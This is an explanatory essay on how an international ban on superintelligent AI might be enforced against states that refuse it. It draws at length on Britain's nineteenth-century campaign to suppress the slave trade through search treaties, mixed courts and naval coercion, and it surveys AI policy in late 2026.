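# Enforcing an international ban on dangerous AI against states that refuse it: the record of slave trade suppression

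## The problem of states that stay outside a ban

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. Some researchers, politicians and campaign groups want governments to forbid anyone to build it, and many of them want an international ban because a national law stops at the border. But a treaty binds only the states that join it. A state that stays out (a non-party, in legal language) has no duty to stop and may have good reasons to continue. The question is whether a dominant power or a coalition can enforce a ban on frontier AI against states that never agreed to it. Frontier AI here means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day and the work of building stronger ones.

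No state has yet tried to enforce a ban on dangerous AI against states that refuse it, but Britain tried something similar with the Atlantic slave trade. Parliament outlawed the trade for British subjects in 1807, and for the next sixty years British governments used treaties, bribes, special courts and warships to make other countries stop too. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape call this the most expensive international moral action in modern history, at nearly 2 percent of national income a year.

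### Free riding

A free rider is a state that benefits from other states' restraint while it continues the banned activity. An example with made-up numbers shows why free riding is hard to prevent.

Three states, A, B and C, each decide whether to continue frontier AI development or stop. Every state that continues costs all three states 4 points, itself included, because it raises the risk of a disaster that would cross borders. Continuing also brings a private gain in military and commercial advantage, and that gain grows as rivals drop out: 5 points with two rivals still in the race, 7 with one, 10 with none. From C's side the choice looks like this:

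| What A and B do | C continues | C stops | C's gain from continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 5 − 12 = −7 | −8 | 1 |
| One continues, one stops | 7 − 8 = −1 | −4 | 3 |
| Both stop | 10 − 4 = 6 | 0 | 6 |

In every row, C does better by continuing. A and B face the same table, so all three continue and end up at −7 each, although a ban that held would have left them all at 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma with three players. The last column matters most for enforcement because it shows that the last holdout takes the largest penalty to move. When A and B stop, C's reason to continue becomes six times as strong. A penalty of 2 would have made C stop when all three were racing, but once the other two have stopped, the penalty has to exceed 6.

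Enforcement is also open to free riding. Stopping C is worth 4 points to A and 4 to B. If it takes 5 points' worth of effort, neither will do it alone, even though together they would come out ahead. Similarly, Kaufmann and Pape point out that under realism, the school of thought on which states pursue security and power above all, a state should take up a moral cause that requires sacrifice only if every important military power joins in and they share the burden equally. Neither condition held for Britain's campaign against the slave trade.

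Supporters of a ban can object that the example makes the danger too small. If the harm is 11 points instead of 4, a state that builds alone gets 10 − 11 = −1, so it stops without any pressure. Some people in the industry see the stakes that way. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity" on the current path. If every government agreed with Scholz, there would be nobody to enforce a ban against. Enforcement is needed against a government that looks at the same evidence and puts the harm at 4, or at 1. A good part of the enforcement problem is therefore a disagreement about risk, and evidence that changed minds would reduce the need for penalties.

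The sugar trade is a real case of rivals gaining from one state's restraint. By Kaufmann and Pape's figures, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly 25 percent in the thirty-five years after abolition, while production in competing slave economies rose by more than 210 percent. Britain's share of world output fell from 55 percent in 1805 to 15 percent by 1850. The 1807 ban does not explain all of that, since Britain also freed its own slaves from 1833 and world demand was growing. Still, production shifted in the direction expected from the table. The history lacks the other half of the example, because foreign slave trading did terrible harm to Africans but did not put Britain in danger.

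### Three kinds of reluctant state

"States that stay outside" is a loose phrase, and it covers at least three situations that call for different remedies.

An open refuser publicly rejects the ban. Spain and Portugal were open refusers in 1807, having promised Britain nothing. Other states cannot accuse such a state of breaking its word, so they have to buy its consent, pressure it or use force.

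A state can also sign a ban and not enforce it. Brazil and Spain both had laws against importing slaves into Brazil and Cuba long before the imports ended. Kaufmann and Pape date the end of the traffic to when the authorities decided, under British coercion, to apply those bans, in 1850 in Brazil and 1867 in Cuba. A signature is useful even if the state ignores it, because it gives other states grounds for complaint and sometimes a right to inspect. But a signatory's cheating is harder to detect than an open refusal to sign.

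A sheltering state's territory or ship registry protects people who do the banned business, though the state may do little of it itself. In peacetime, a merchant ship on the high seas is normally subject only to the authority of the country where it is registered. The United States banned slave imports in 1808 but, as Kaufmann and Pape note, took almost no steps until 1862 to keep slavers from using its flag. Slavers could switch flags as treaties restricted them. An AI developer can avoid restrictions in a similar way by renting chips in a third country. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on this practice, restricting the chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

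### Why enforcement runs through chips

Most proposals for enforcing an AI ban concentrate on compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, and on the specialised chips that supply it, mainly because chips are physical objects. Algorithms and trained models are harder to count or to stop at a border, since an algorithm is an idea and a trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy in an afternoon. Training a frontier model, however, takes many thousands of advanced chips running for weeks or months in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town. Very few companies can make those chips, and fewer still make the machines that print them. Lawmakers can also write a compute limit as a number, because engineers measure a training run by its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform.

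It is less clear how long this will last. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was the most advanced one that China could buy under licence. He said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own supply, in which it was "probably many years behind" (reported by AsiaOne). Bessent was defending the administration's own policy, so his estimate deserves some caution. If China does catch up, foreign governments will no longer be able to cut off its chips, although they could still look for its data centres. Better algorithms also weaken this control, because they let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations.

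### The politics of a ban in late 2026

No international ban on superintelligence exists as of December 2026. The nearest thing to a national ban is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in Washington on 23 September. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Individuals who break the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors set a lower bar for superintelligence than the usual definition does, since theirs includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

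The bill would also commit the United States to preventing superintelligence anywhere in the world through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. Sanders and Casar do not say what should happen if a country refuses a ban despite these measures.

Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, even with endorsements from employees of leading AI companies. Republicans have since lost ground in the November midterm elections. But the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill after the new Congress convenes in January 2027, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI.

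Trump took the same line abroad. AI dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly's annual debate, in the week that Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill. On the Monday, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. This account comes from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. In *Statement*, its president, Aguirre (2026), welcomed the speeches and asked for more practical measures. The institute's list includes licensing, legal liability, a halt to AI systems that improve themselves, and exclusion from national markets for companies that fail basic safety requirements. Any country could adopt these without a treaty. Market exclusion would also put some pressure on foreign companies if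 the market was large enough to matter to them.

Other campaigners want the prohibition itself. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments that same week to act before another warning shot. Draft treaties with rules for non-parties already exist, but no government has adopted one.

China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI, as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Two days later, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments confirmed that they would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and hold another exchange in November. The White House calls this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name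 for AI of every sort, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains. The two governments are not discussing a ban on ASI.

The agenda for November was more modest, though not trivial. The Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, drew on people close to the negotiations and expected the two sides to discuss which risks count as major, which incidents each must report and how quickly, and what should follow if one of them fails to report. The last item is a small question of enforcement. Bessent described the agenda on 10 November as an exchange of methods for testing models before release, plus the incident channel. The agenda included no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

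Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It says Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reported a broader deal, but neither Bessent nor Xinhua mentioned one.

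It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. Xinhua reported no session of the dialogue in Shenzhen, and five days later Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month. Neither government appears to have published a result since. The dispute over chips continues, and the two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

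So the country with the strongest AI industry openly refuses a ban for now. Its policy would have to change sharply before it would enforce one on other states.

### The trade that Britain gave up in 1807

Such changes do happen. In 1805, few people would have expected Britain to suppress the slave trade. British ships had carried 52 percent of captives transported across the Atlantic since 1791, and British colonies grew more than half of the world's sugar with slave labour. Both shares were rising, by Kaufmann and Pape's account, and British West Indian sugar was worth about 4 percent of Britain's national income. They attribute the reversal largely to domestic politics. The abolitionists saw the trade as one of many corruptions in English society, and at key moments a mainstream faction needed their support.

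In 1806 Parliament banned British subjects from supplying slaves to foreign colonies. The Abolition Act of 1807 closed the rest of the British trade, forbidding any slave ship to leave a British port after 1 May of that year. The Act did not free people already enslaved, and it did not bind foreigners. Denmark had banned the trade a few years earlier, but its share was tiny, so Britain was the first leading carrier to leave the trade.

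The problem of states that stay outside a ban is the main reason to compare this history with a ban on AI. The slave trade was very profitable and inherently international, and traders could move to another port or flag when one state closed its own. Britain, the largest participant, then gave it up and had to decide what to do about the states that continued. If the United States passed the Sanders bill, it would be in much the same position.

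The British wrongly expected other nations to follow quickly. European colonies in the West Indies, together with the United States and Brazil, had imported 771,000 slaves in the 1790s. Between 1811 and 1850, ships still carried an average of 525,000 across the Atlantic every decade. Kaufmann and Pape describe the trade as continuing "almost unabated", which is a little strong for a fall of about a third. But Britain had carried half of the trade before it left. If its share in the 1790s was also about 52 percent, the remaining carriers had moved some 370,000 people in that decade and later expanded their trade by roughly 40 percent. This is only a rough estimate, partly because the 1790s total counts arrivals and the later one counts people shipped.

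The demand for slaves came from a few places. France kept importing slaves into its colonies for a time and ended slavery there in 1848. The main remaining buyers were the plantations of Brazil and Cuba. Brazil belonged to Portugal until 1822 and Cuba to Spain throughout, so Britain had to begin with the Portuguese and Spanish crowns.

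## Britain's search treaties with Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands

Before Britain had a search treaty with any foreign crown, it seized foreign slave ships under the laws of war. Its navy claimed a right of search, under which a warship could stop any merchant ship on the high seas to check whether it belonged to the enemy or was helping them. If the boarding party found captives, the warship's captain could take the ship to a vice admiralty court, a British colonial court for maritime cases, and claim it as a prize. Martinez (2008), in *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law*, traces this practice through the British courts and explains why it could not continue after the war.

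### From The Amedie to Le Louis

The leading wartime case concerned The Amedie, an American-flagged ship that a British warship captured in 1808 on its way from Africa to Cuba with 105 captives. The court on Tortola condemned the ship, meaning that it ruled the capture lawful and took the ship from its owner. In 1810 the appeal court in London agreed. Its judges admitted that Britain could not legislate for other countries, and that neither treaty nor custom completely banned the slave trade. But Parliament had declared the trade contrary to justice and humanity, so the judges thought a British court could presume it unlawful and leave the owner to prove that his own country's law allowed it. An American owner could not, because Congress had banned the trade too. The captives went free and the captors received the ship.

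Martinez finds that British vice admiralty courts tried 27 of the slave ships that set out in 1810, about 17 percent of that year's known voyages. The share reached 20 percent in 1814. Both percentages are probably too high, because historians know of voyages partly from court records. Portugal protested in 1813 about the seizure of its slave ships, and British searches of American ships of all kinds helped bring on the War of 1812.

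The reasoning in The Amedie depended on a search that the law of war already allowed. In peacetime, a British captain had no general right to board a foreign merchant ship unless he suspected piracy, so he could not lawfully find out whether it carried captives. The government conceded this in July 1816. The courts reached the same conclusion on 15 December 1817 in Le Louis, the case of a French slaver that the navy had seized in 1816 and the vice admiralty court at Sierra Leone had condemned.

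Sir William Scott, judge of the High Court of Admiralty, reversed the condemnation. He held that in peacetime no state may stop and search another state's ship unless the ship is a pirate or the other state has consented by treaty. Slave trading was not piracy under the general law of nations. France had agreed in 1815 to ban the trade, but that agreement did not give other states permission to search French ships. Scott reached this result even though he accepted that French law forbade what the ship was doing.

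In The Amedie the foreign owner had to show permission to trade in slaves, while in Le Louis the British captor had to show permission to search. British vice admiralty courts tried only 2 percent of the known slaving voyages that set out in 1817. After Le Louis, Britain could no longer enforce a ban on another state's ships just because that state had banned the trade. It needed each state's consent to search them.

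### The price of consent

In 1814 more than 750,000 of Britain's roughly 12 million people, voters and non-voters alike, signed petitions against a peace treaty that let France resume slave trading for five years. The Foreign Secretary, Viscount Castlereagh, privately thought it wrong to force abolition on other nations. "Morals were never well taught by the sword," he wrote. But he now had to show results, so he tried offering other nations money.

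Spain was short of funds but turned down a British loan of 10 million Spanish dollars in 1814. It offered instead to ban the slave trade everywhere except between the equator and ten degrees north, which Britain refused. In the treaty of 23 September 1817, Spain accepted £400,000, which covered claims for ships that Britain had seized during the war and compensated Spain for the loss of the trade.

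Portugal was easier to press because it relied on British money and military support. In January 1815 it agreed to ban the trade north of the equator. Britain promised £300,000 for Portuguese ships that British courts had wrongly condemned, and forgave what remained of a £600,000 loan. It apparently did not pay the £300,000 at the time, because a treaty of 28 July 1817 promised the same sum in two instalments with interest. Hansard's *Slave Trade Portugal*, part of the official record of debates, reports that Viscount Palmerston, a later Foreign Secretary, told the House of Commons in 1839 that the payment to Portugal as a nation was £450,000 to £460,000, with more than £300,000 for shipowners on top. The first figure is probably the balance of the forgiven loan, which would make his account consistent with the treaties.

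The Dutch had promised in 1814 to ban the trade, and they seem to have needed little persuasion to accept searches as well in a treaty of 4 May 1818.

Martinez finds it unclear why Spain and Portugal agreed, since the payments were far less than real abolition would have cost them. Perhaps they accepted so little because they did not expect to lose the trade. For many years afterwards, neither government made a serious effort to stop it.

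### What a British captain could do

The three treaties followed one pattern. The right of search was mutual, so a Spanish warship could stop a British merchant ship and vice versa, although the British navy made nearly all the captures. Only warships carrying special written instructions could search, and they could search only merchant ships of the two signatories. The officer needed reasonable grounds to suspect that slaves were aboard. Under the instructions, he had to search mildly and send someone of suitable rank, to avoid offending a friendly country. If he found slaves whom the treaty forbade the ship to carry, he could detain it and take it to a mixed court, where judges from both countries decided whether the seizure was lawful.

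The treaties differed in where they applied. The Dutch ban covered every ocean. Spain banned the trade north of the equator as soon as the treaty took effect and everywhere from 30 May 1820, with five months' grace for ships that had already left port lawfully. Portugal still allowed the trade south of the equator for ships that were supplying its own possessions and carried a Portuguese passport for the voyage.

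A British captain therefore had to know a ship's nationality, its position and what it was carrying. If in 1821 he met a Spanish ship and a Portuguese ship five degrees south of the equator, each with 300 captives aboard, he could seize the Spanish ship but had to let the Portuguese one sail on to Brazil.

Later amendments changed what counted as evidence, as the last two rows of the table show.

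| | Netherlands | Spain | Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search treaty | May 1818 | September 1817 | July 1817 |
| Area of the ban | Everywhere | North of the equator at first, everywhere from May 1820 | North of the equator, plus any trade to non-Portuguese possessions |
| Seizure if captives had been aboard earlier in the voyage | December 1822 | December 1822 | March 1823 |
| Seizure for slaving equipment alone | January 1823 | June 1835 | July 1842 |

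Most of these dates come from pdavis.nl, a naval history website. It lists an equipment clause for Portugal in 1823, but this looks like a mistake. Martinez describes the 1823 articles as covering ships that had carried slaves earlier in the voyage, and British ministers were still asking Portugal for an equipment clause in 1839.

### The equator and the empty hold

The Portuguese exemption left most of Portugal's slave trade untouched, because most of it went to Brazil. In the 1834 case of the Maria da Gloria, for example, a British warship captured the ship with more than 400 captives aboard and took it to the mixed court at Rio de Janeiro, which refused the case on the ground that the ship was Portuguese and not Brazilian. A prize crew then sailed it back across the Atlantic to Sierra Leone. The mixed court there found that the capture had taken place south of the equator and released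 the ship, which left for the Americas with its captives still aboard. Joseph Denman, the young lieutenant in charge of the prize crew, spent four months on the ship and campaigned against the trade for years afterwards.

The two British judges who released the ship told Palmerston of their distress and hoped that the case would help him get a better treaty. Palmerston blamed the court at Rio, which he thought had misread the law by treating the ship as Portuguese. The owner was a merchant living in Rio, and Palmerston held that a merchant's nationality depended on where he lived and did business. By that rule the ship was Brazilian, and the Portuguese exemption did not protect it.

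The other gap was the need to find captives aboard. A ship on its way to Africa with chains, planks and food for hundreds was immune until it had loaded people, so a patrol had to wait for the crime it was there to prevent. The rule also gave captains a reason to get rid of their captives before a search. pdavis.nl notes that crews often landed them in haste, or even threw them overboard, when a naval cruiser came into sight. The amendments of 1822 and 1823 removed some of that incentive by letting courts condemn a ship on proof that it had carried slaves earlier in the voyage. Judges considered the ship's papers, witnesses' statements and even the lingering smell of the hold. But a ship that had not yet loaded captives was still immune.

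### The equipment clause

An equipment clause allowed a captor to seize a ship for the way it was fitted out. Britain's own version, in an Act of 1839, lists ten signs. pdavis.nl's *Legislation on the slave trade* reprints the text:

- hatches with open gratings, where ordinary merchant ships had closed ones
- more partitions in the hold or on deck than lawful trade required
- spare planks ready to lay as a second deck, for slaves
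- shackles, bolts or handcuffs
- more drinking water than the crew needed
- an extraordinary number of water casks
- more mess tubs than the crew needed
- an unusually large boiler, or more than one of ordinary size
- far more rice, maize, manioc flour or other food than the crew could eat, unless the ship's papers listed it as cargo
- more matting than the crew needed

Any one of these was enough for a court to presume that the ship was a slaver. The owner or master then had to prove that the voyage was lawful and required the suspicious items. Almost everything on the list except the shackles had an innocent use, and usually the quantity was the sign of a slaver. The Act made an allowance for palm oil ships, which also needed many casks. Their masters could produce a certificate from the customs house at the port of departure, stating that the owners had given security to use the casks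 only for lawful goods.

The Dutch readily accepted an equipment clause in 1823, but by then slavers rarely used the Dutch flag. Spain mattered far more. The British judges at Sierra Leone repeatedly asked for the clause, but Spain was still refusing it in 1830. Spain agreed to it in principle in September 1834 and signed the treaty on 28 June 1835. In January 1836, Spanish officials in Havana had still not received word of the treaty.

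Over their lifetime the mixed courts condemned at least 225 ships with no slaves aboard. Martinez estimates that these ships would have carried 90,000 people, at an average of 400 each, but warns that nobody knows how many of those people the dealers put on other ships instead. The figure is best read as the carrying capacity the traders lost.

### From the Spanish flag to others

After Britain's 1835 treaty with Spain, a slave trader with an empty but fully equipped ship risked capture under the Spanish flag and was fairly safe under the Portuguese one. In Martinez's data on ship registration, voyages under the Spanish flag fall noticeably after the treaty, while those under the Portuguese flag rise sharply. She is cautious about attributing these changes to the treaty, because the whole trade was growing in those years and other factors may have favoured the Portuguese flag.

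The Sierra Leone commissioners' annual report, available on pdavis.nl as *Report of Mixed Courts at Sierra Leone for 1840*, describes 20 captured ships that worked the slave trade to Cuba. Nine flew the Spanish flag, seven the American and four the Portuguese. Of the 15 that had sailed from Havana, only four flew the Spanish flag.

One year's figures cannot show a change over time, and these probably understate the switching. The mixed court could condemn a ship under the Spanish treaty only if it found that the ship was really Spanish, so a ship whose foreign papers held up would not be on the list. The judges had become good at identifying Spanish ships that carried foreign papers. In 1838 they dealt with the schooner Sirse, which had a Portuguese flag, Portuguese documents and unmistakable slaving equipment. The equipment counted only against a Spanish ship, so the judges examined the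 schooner's course of trade, found it Spanish and condemned the ship. By 1840 the navy could also take Portuguese-flagged slavers to other courts. The vice admiralty court at Sierra Leone condemned ten of them that year, in addition to the 20 ships in the Cuba trade.

Slave ships could easily get a new flag. The Portuguese consul in Havana issued them papers until British complaints led Lisbon to withdraw his authority. Palmerston told the Commons that many of the "Portuguese" slavers belonged to Spaniards and to pirates of all nations, who had switched to the Portuguese flag as each other flag became unsafe. His estimate that ships under that flag carried 100,000 Africans a year is hard to believe, since Kaufmann and Pape's average for the whole Atlantic trade is about half that. But the flag was clearly in wide use among slavers. Another member of Parliament, Stephen Lushington, had a Rio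 shipping gazette showing 69 Portuguese-flagged vessels off the port on one day in May 1839.

### The Act of 1839

Palmerston had by then spent more than four years asking Portugal for a treaty like Spain's. Lisbon wanted a British guarantee of its African colonies, control over the captives the navy freed, and a treaty that would expire after eight or ten years. Britain refused all three. Palmerston argued that an expiry date would let the trade start again. The Earl of Minto, the minister responsible for the navy, told the Lords that Portugal had sent a new governor to St Thomas, an island off West Africa, in a ship equipped as a slaver (Hansard, *Portuguese Slave Trade*).

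Palmerston decided to act without a new treaty, arguing that Portugal had already consented in the old ones. It had promised to let its flag carry slaves only to its own possessions across the Atlantic. When Brazil became independent, Portugal had no such possessions left, so every slaving voyage under its flag broke the promise. Britain had paid for that promise and, in his view, could enforce it. Palmerston also believed that a slave-trading faction controlled the government in Lisbon, and that some ministers there might be glad to have Britain decide the matter for them. Martinez shows that Palmerston knew the legal argument was debatable. In private he wrote that if Portugal declared war it would be "so much the better", since Britain could use several of its colonies.

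The Duke of Wellington, a former prime minister, led the opposition to the bill. He agreed that Portugal was bound to stop the trade and that Britain could insist on it. But he thought the bill amounted to war by Act of Parliament, justified by a one-sided preamble. The preamble left out, for example, a separate article of 1817 that kept the old arrangements in force for fifteen years after Portugal abolished the trade. The Lords rejected the bill. They then asked the Queen to order the navy to act, and on 8 August, according to Hansard, she promised to do so. Palmerston brought in a second bill without the accusations against Portugal.

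Wellington opposed that bill too, this time relying partly on Le Louis. In a protest printed in full in Hansard's *Suppression of the Slave Trade*, he and seven other peers pointed out that England's greatest Admiralty judge had declared peacetime search illegal. They did not name Scott, but Lord Ellenborough did in debate, as The Spectator reported that August. Wellington worried most about ships of other nations. A British officer who suspected that a ship under French colours was really a Portuguese slaver could find out only by boarding it, and if he was wrong, he had broken Britain's treaty with France. Minto answered that officers already boarded doubtful ships and would do nothing new under the Act. Lord Brougham, a longtime abolitionist, said that if Parliament exempted other flags, any Portuguese slaver could avoid search by flying the French one.

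Wellington accepted the use of pressure. He said that if the government openly threatened war on states that broke their treaties, it would have what it wanted "by return of post". But he objected to acts of war carried out under the name of law enforcement.

He had the better legal argument. Le Louis left room for search by treaty, and Portugal had signed such a treaty in 1817, but it covered ships that had carried captives in the forbidden trade and sent those ships to a mixed court. The Act, which became law on 24 August 1839, went well beyond the treaty. It allowed the navy to seize Portuguese slavers on either side of the equator, on the evidence of their equipment alone, and to bring them before British judges. It applied the same rules to ships that could not prove any nationality. It also barred lawsuits in British courts against the officers who made the seizures. Palmerston had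 told the Commons that officers would otherwise face harassing proceedings, which suggests he was not sure the officers would win.

Portugal called the Act "a flagrant violation of international law" but did not fight. After nearly three years of seizures, it signed a new treaty in July 1842, which included an equipment clause, applied on both sides of the equator and set up new mixed courts. Portugal also passed strict laws and began to prosecute some slavers in earnest. Britain had paid for Portugal's partial consent in 1815 and used naval force to get the rest. But Portugal was an easy target. It was much weaker than Britain and, as Palmerston pointed out, had no plantation colonies left that needed slaves, so it gave up less than Spain or Brazil would have. Britain used the same method against Brazil in 1845, with the Aberdeen Act.

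Slavers stopped using the Portuguese flag after 1842, and many sailed under no flag. Palmerston had foreseen this, so the Act covered ships without a nationality. When the navy took such a ship to a British court, no government could protest on its behalf. But the crew may have thought the risk worth taking, because they were harder to prosecute without papers showing a home country.

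## The mixed courts that judged captured slave ships

Under the search treaties, a Spanish, Portuguese or Dutch ship went before a mixed court, with one British judge and one from the ship's country. Britain's own courts dealt with ships that had no papers.

Foreign governments had good reasons to want that second judge. British officers earned prize money when a court condemned a ship. By Martinez's account, the commander of one fast cruiser made £2,628 this way between 1839 and 1843. If British judges had sat alone, Britain would have ruled on captures from which its own officers profited. The vice admiralty court in Sierra Leone, a British colony in West Africa, had also illegally condemned Spanish, Portuguese and Dutch ships between 1815 and 1817. Haslam notes in *International Criminal Law and Legal Memories of Abolition* that Parliament acknowledged this in an Act of 1821.

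Britain had just as little reason to trust foreign judges, since the national courts of its treaty partners often released obvious slavers. As a compromise, judges from both countries sat together. Each treaty set up two of these mixed courts, one in a British possession and one in the partner's territory. The first opened in 1819 in Freetown (Sierra Leone), Havana, Rio de Janeiro and Suriname. The Rio court was Portuguese and British at first, and Brazil took over the Portuguese seats after independence.

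Each state appointed a judge and an arbitrator, neither of whom had to be a lawyer. At Freetown, where tropical disease killed many Europeans, the British judge initially earned £3,000 a year, 50% more than the colony's governor (Bethell, 1966, *The Mixed Commissions for the Suppression of the Transatlantic Slave Trade*). The judges took instructions from their governments, so they were not independent in the modern sense. The Foreign Office told the British judges when it thought they had misread the law, and once ordered them to write in black ink.

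### The Perpetuo Defensor at Freetown

In April 1826 Captain Bullen of the British warship Maidstone seized the Brazilian slave ship Perpetuo Defensor. It had taken on 473 captives north of the equator, where the treaty banned the trade, and 49 of them had died before Bullen arrived. But he caught the ship south of the equator, where the treaty gave him no right to detain it. Haslam reconstructs what happened next from the court's records.

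A captor normally put a junior officer and a few sailors aboard as a prize crew, to sail the ship to the nearest court that could hear the case. This was dangerous work. Her Majesty's Commissioners' *Report of Mixed Courts at Sierra Leone for 1845* records that Brazilian slavers held on a captured schooner, the Felicidade, murdered the British officer and seamen in charge of it that year. It also records that four ships sent to Freetown's vice admiralty court in 1845 had 2,829 captives aboard when the navy took them, of whom only 2,032 lived to be freed.

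The Perpetuo Defensor reached Freetown on 23 May. Officials quarantined the captives, moving about 240 healthy people to a government ship and leaving the sick where they were.

In an ordinary case, the captor handed over the ship's papers and a sworn account of the capture. The registrar, who ran the court's office, asked witnesses from both ships a standard list of questions and wrote down their answers. The judges worked mainly from this file, and a representative for each side argued the case. The treaties set a target of twenty days for reaching a judgment.

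This case took four months. Bullen first argued that he could hold the ship because one captive, Cacow, claimed to be a British subject. Cacow died four days after reaching Freetown, and in June Bullen learned that the court could not rule on the basis of that claim. He offered to give back the ship and everyone on it. The master refused because he wanted damages as well, so the case continued.

On 4 July the colony's chief justice turned down a second application to free the captives. The acting governor landed the healthy group the next day without asking the mixed court. The 88 people still on the slaver then rose against its crew, and the master, afraid for his life, let them go ashore too.

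The court ruled on 28 September that the capture was unlawful and ordered the ship returned to its owner with damages. It also set a sum for the loss of 364 slaves, to be paid only if the British and Brazilian governments agreed that this was consistent with the treaty, which they never did. The people ashore stayed free in practice, although the court had not freed them.

### Drawing lots for the deciding vote

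Nobody could appeal a mixed court's decision. If the two judges disagreed, the court drew lots between the two arbitrators, and the winner cast the deciding vote.

According to Martinez, the Anglo-Brazilian court at Freetown decided 109 cases, and a Brazilian judge took part in only 28. The two judges agreed in 18 of those. In the other ten, the arbitrator always sided with the judge from his own country. The outcome of a disputed case was therefore close to a coin toss, though arbitrators elsewhere occasionally voted against their own side.

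In the other 81 cases the British judge decided alone. Judges from both countries fell ill or died, but Brazil was slow to replace its own. The governments had agreed that the court should carry on with whoever was present, so a state that left its seat empty lost most of the protection it had negotiated.

In 1839, British judges at Freetown and Rio began to condemn Brazilian ships for their slaving equipment alone. Brazil had refused to ratify an equipment clause, so Martinez thinks the Brazilian judges who objected probably had the better legal argument. But by Bethell's dates, Brazil had no representative at Freetown between July 1838 and October 1841, and the practice was more than two years old by the time one arrived.

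The choice of arbitrator by lot still decided cases at the end. The last ship before the Freetown court, the Spanish ship America, lost its case in 1864 on the British arbitrator's vote. The last ship before any mixed court, the Portuguese ship Dahomey, went to Luanda in 1866, where a Portuguese arbitrator acquitted it.

### What happened to condemned ships

The court auctioned condemned ships, and the two governments split the proceeds. Britain passed its share on to the captors. The buyers were often slave traders. Of the ships that came before Freetown's mixed and vice admiralty courts in 1845, at least four had been condemned there before. The navy also bought some. One of these, a former Brazilian slaver renamed the Black Joke, became the most successful cruiser on the West African coast.

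Britain asked its partners to let the courts break up condemned ships and sell them in pieces. Spain agreed in 1835, and part of the Freetown shore became known as Destruction Bay. Brazil never agreed, so ships condemned by the Anglo-Brazilian courts kept returning to the trade until those courts closed in 1845.

The mixed courts could not punish the crews. Some went home for trial, but most simply left. The Freetown judges complained in 1841 that these men helped crew other slave ships, which could not have sailed without them.

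### The captor's liability

A captain who seized a ship unlawfully was personally liable for the owner's losses. If the captives could not be returned, he owed their value at the end of the voyage, less an allowance for the number who would normally have died on the way. As a made-up example, suppose a ship carried 300 people whom the owner expected to sell for £50 each, and one in ten would usually have died. The captain would owe 270 × £50, or £13,500, before any deduction for the costs of sale. The real sums could clearly exceed anything an officer earned in prize money.

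The British government guaranteed these payments, so a captain was unlikely to be ruined, but the rule still gave him a reason to keep the people he had rescued locked up. Some captors objected to landing sick captives because it might be impossible to hand them back once they were ashore. In another 1826 case, 163 captives escaped from the Activo while they waited for a verdict at Freetown. The acting governor refused the captor's request to send them back to the ship.

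In 1823 the judges had to decide whether to compensate the owner of the Sinceridade, a Portuguese ship that had been trading illegally when the navy illegally seized it. They worried that paying him would reward a slave trader, but that refusing might encourage naval captains to ignore the treaty's limits on seizures. They referred the question to the two governments. Britain answered that an illegal trader deserved no compensation, but that a court should still not condemn a ship seized outside the permitted area.

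There is little direct evidence of how liability changed officers' behaviour. The best example comes from a lawsuit in the ordinary British courts. Joseph Denman, who had commanded the prize crew of the Maria da Gloria, raided slave traders' warehouses at Gallinas on the African coast in 1840. One trader sued him for £180,000, and Denman did not win until 1848. Meanwhile, a new Foreign Secretary, the Earl of Aberdeen, had circulated legal advice that such raids were unlawful. Martinez finds that inexperienced officers went back to patrolling far from shore, which was safer but less effective. Aberdeen's letter probably influenced them more than the lawsuit did, but both meant that a captain acted at his own risk.

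### How much of the trade reached the courts

The mixed courts heard more than 600 cases in all and freed almost 80,000 people, mostly at Freetown. Her Majesty's Commissioners counted 528 vessels prosecuted there between June 1819 and the end of 1845, of which the courts condemned 501. They also counted 64,625 people freed but only 56,935 registered. They do not explain the gap of nearly 7,700, though some of these people probably died before they could be registered.

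Martinez used a database of nearly 35,000 known slaving voyages to find out what share of the trade this was. Of the known voyages that set out between 1830 and 1845, an average of 18.8 percent a year ended in a mixed court. The share peaked at 39 percent in 1835.

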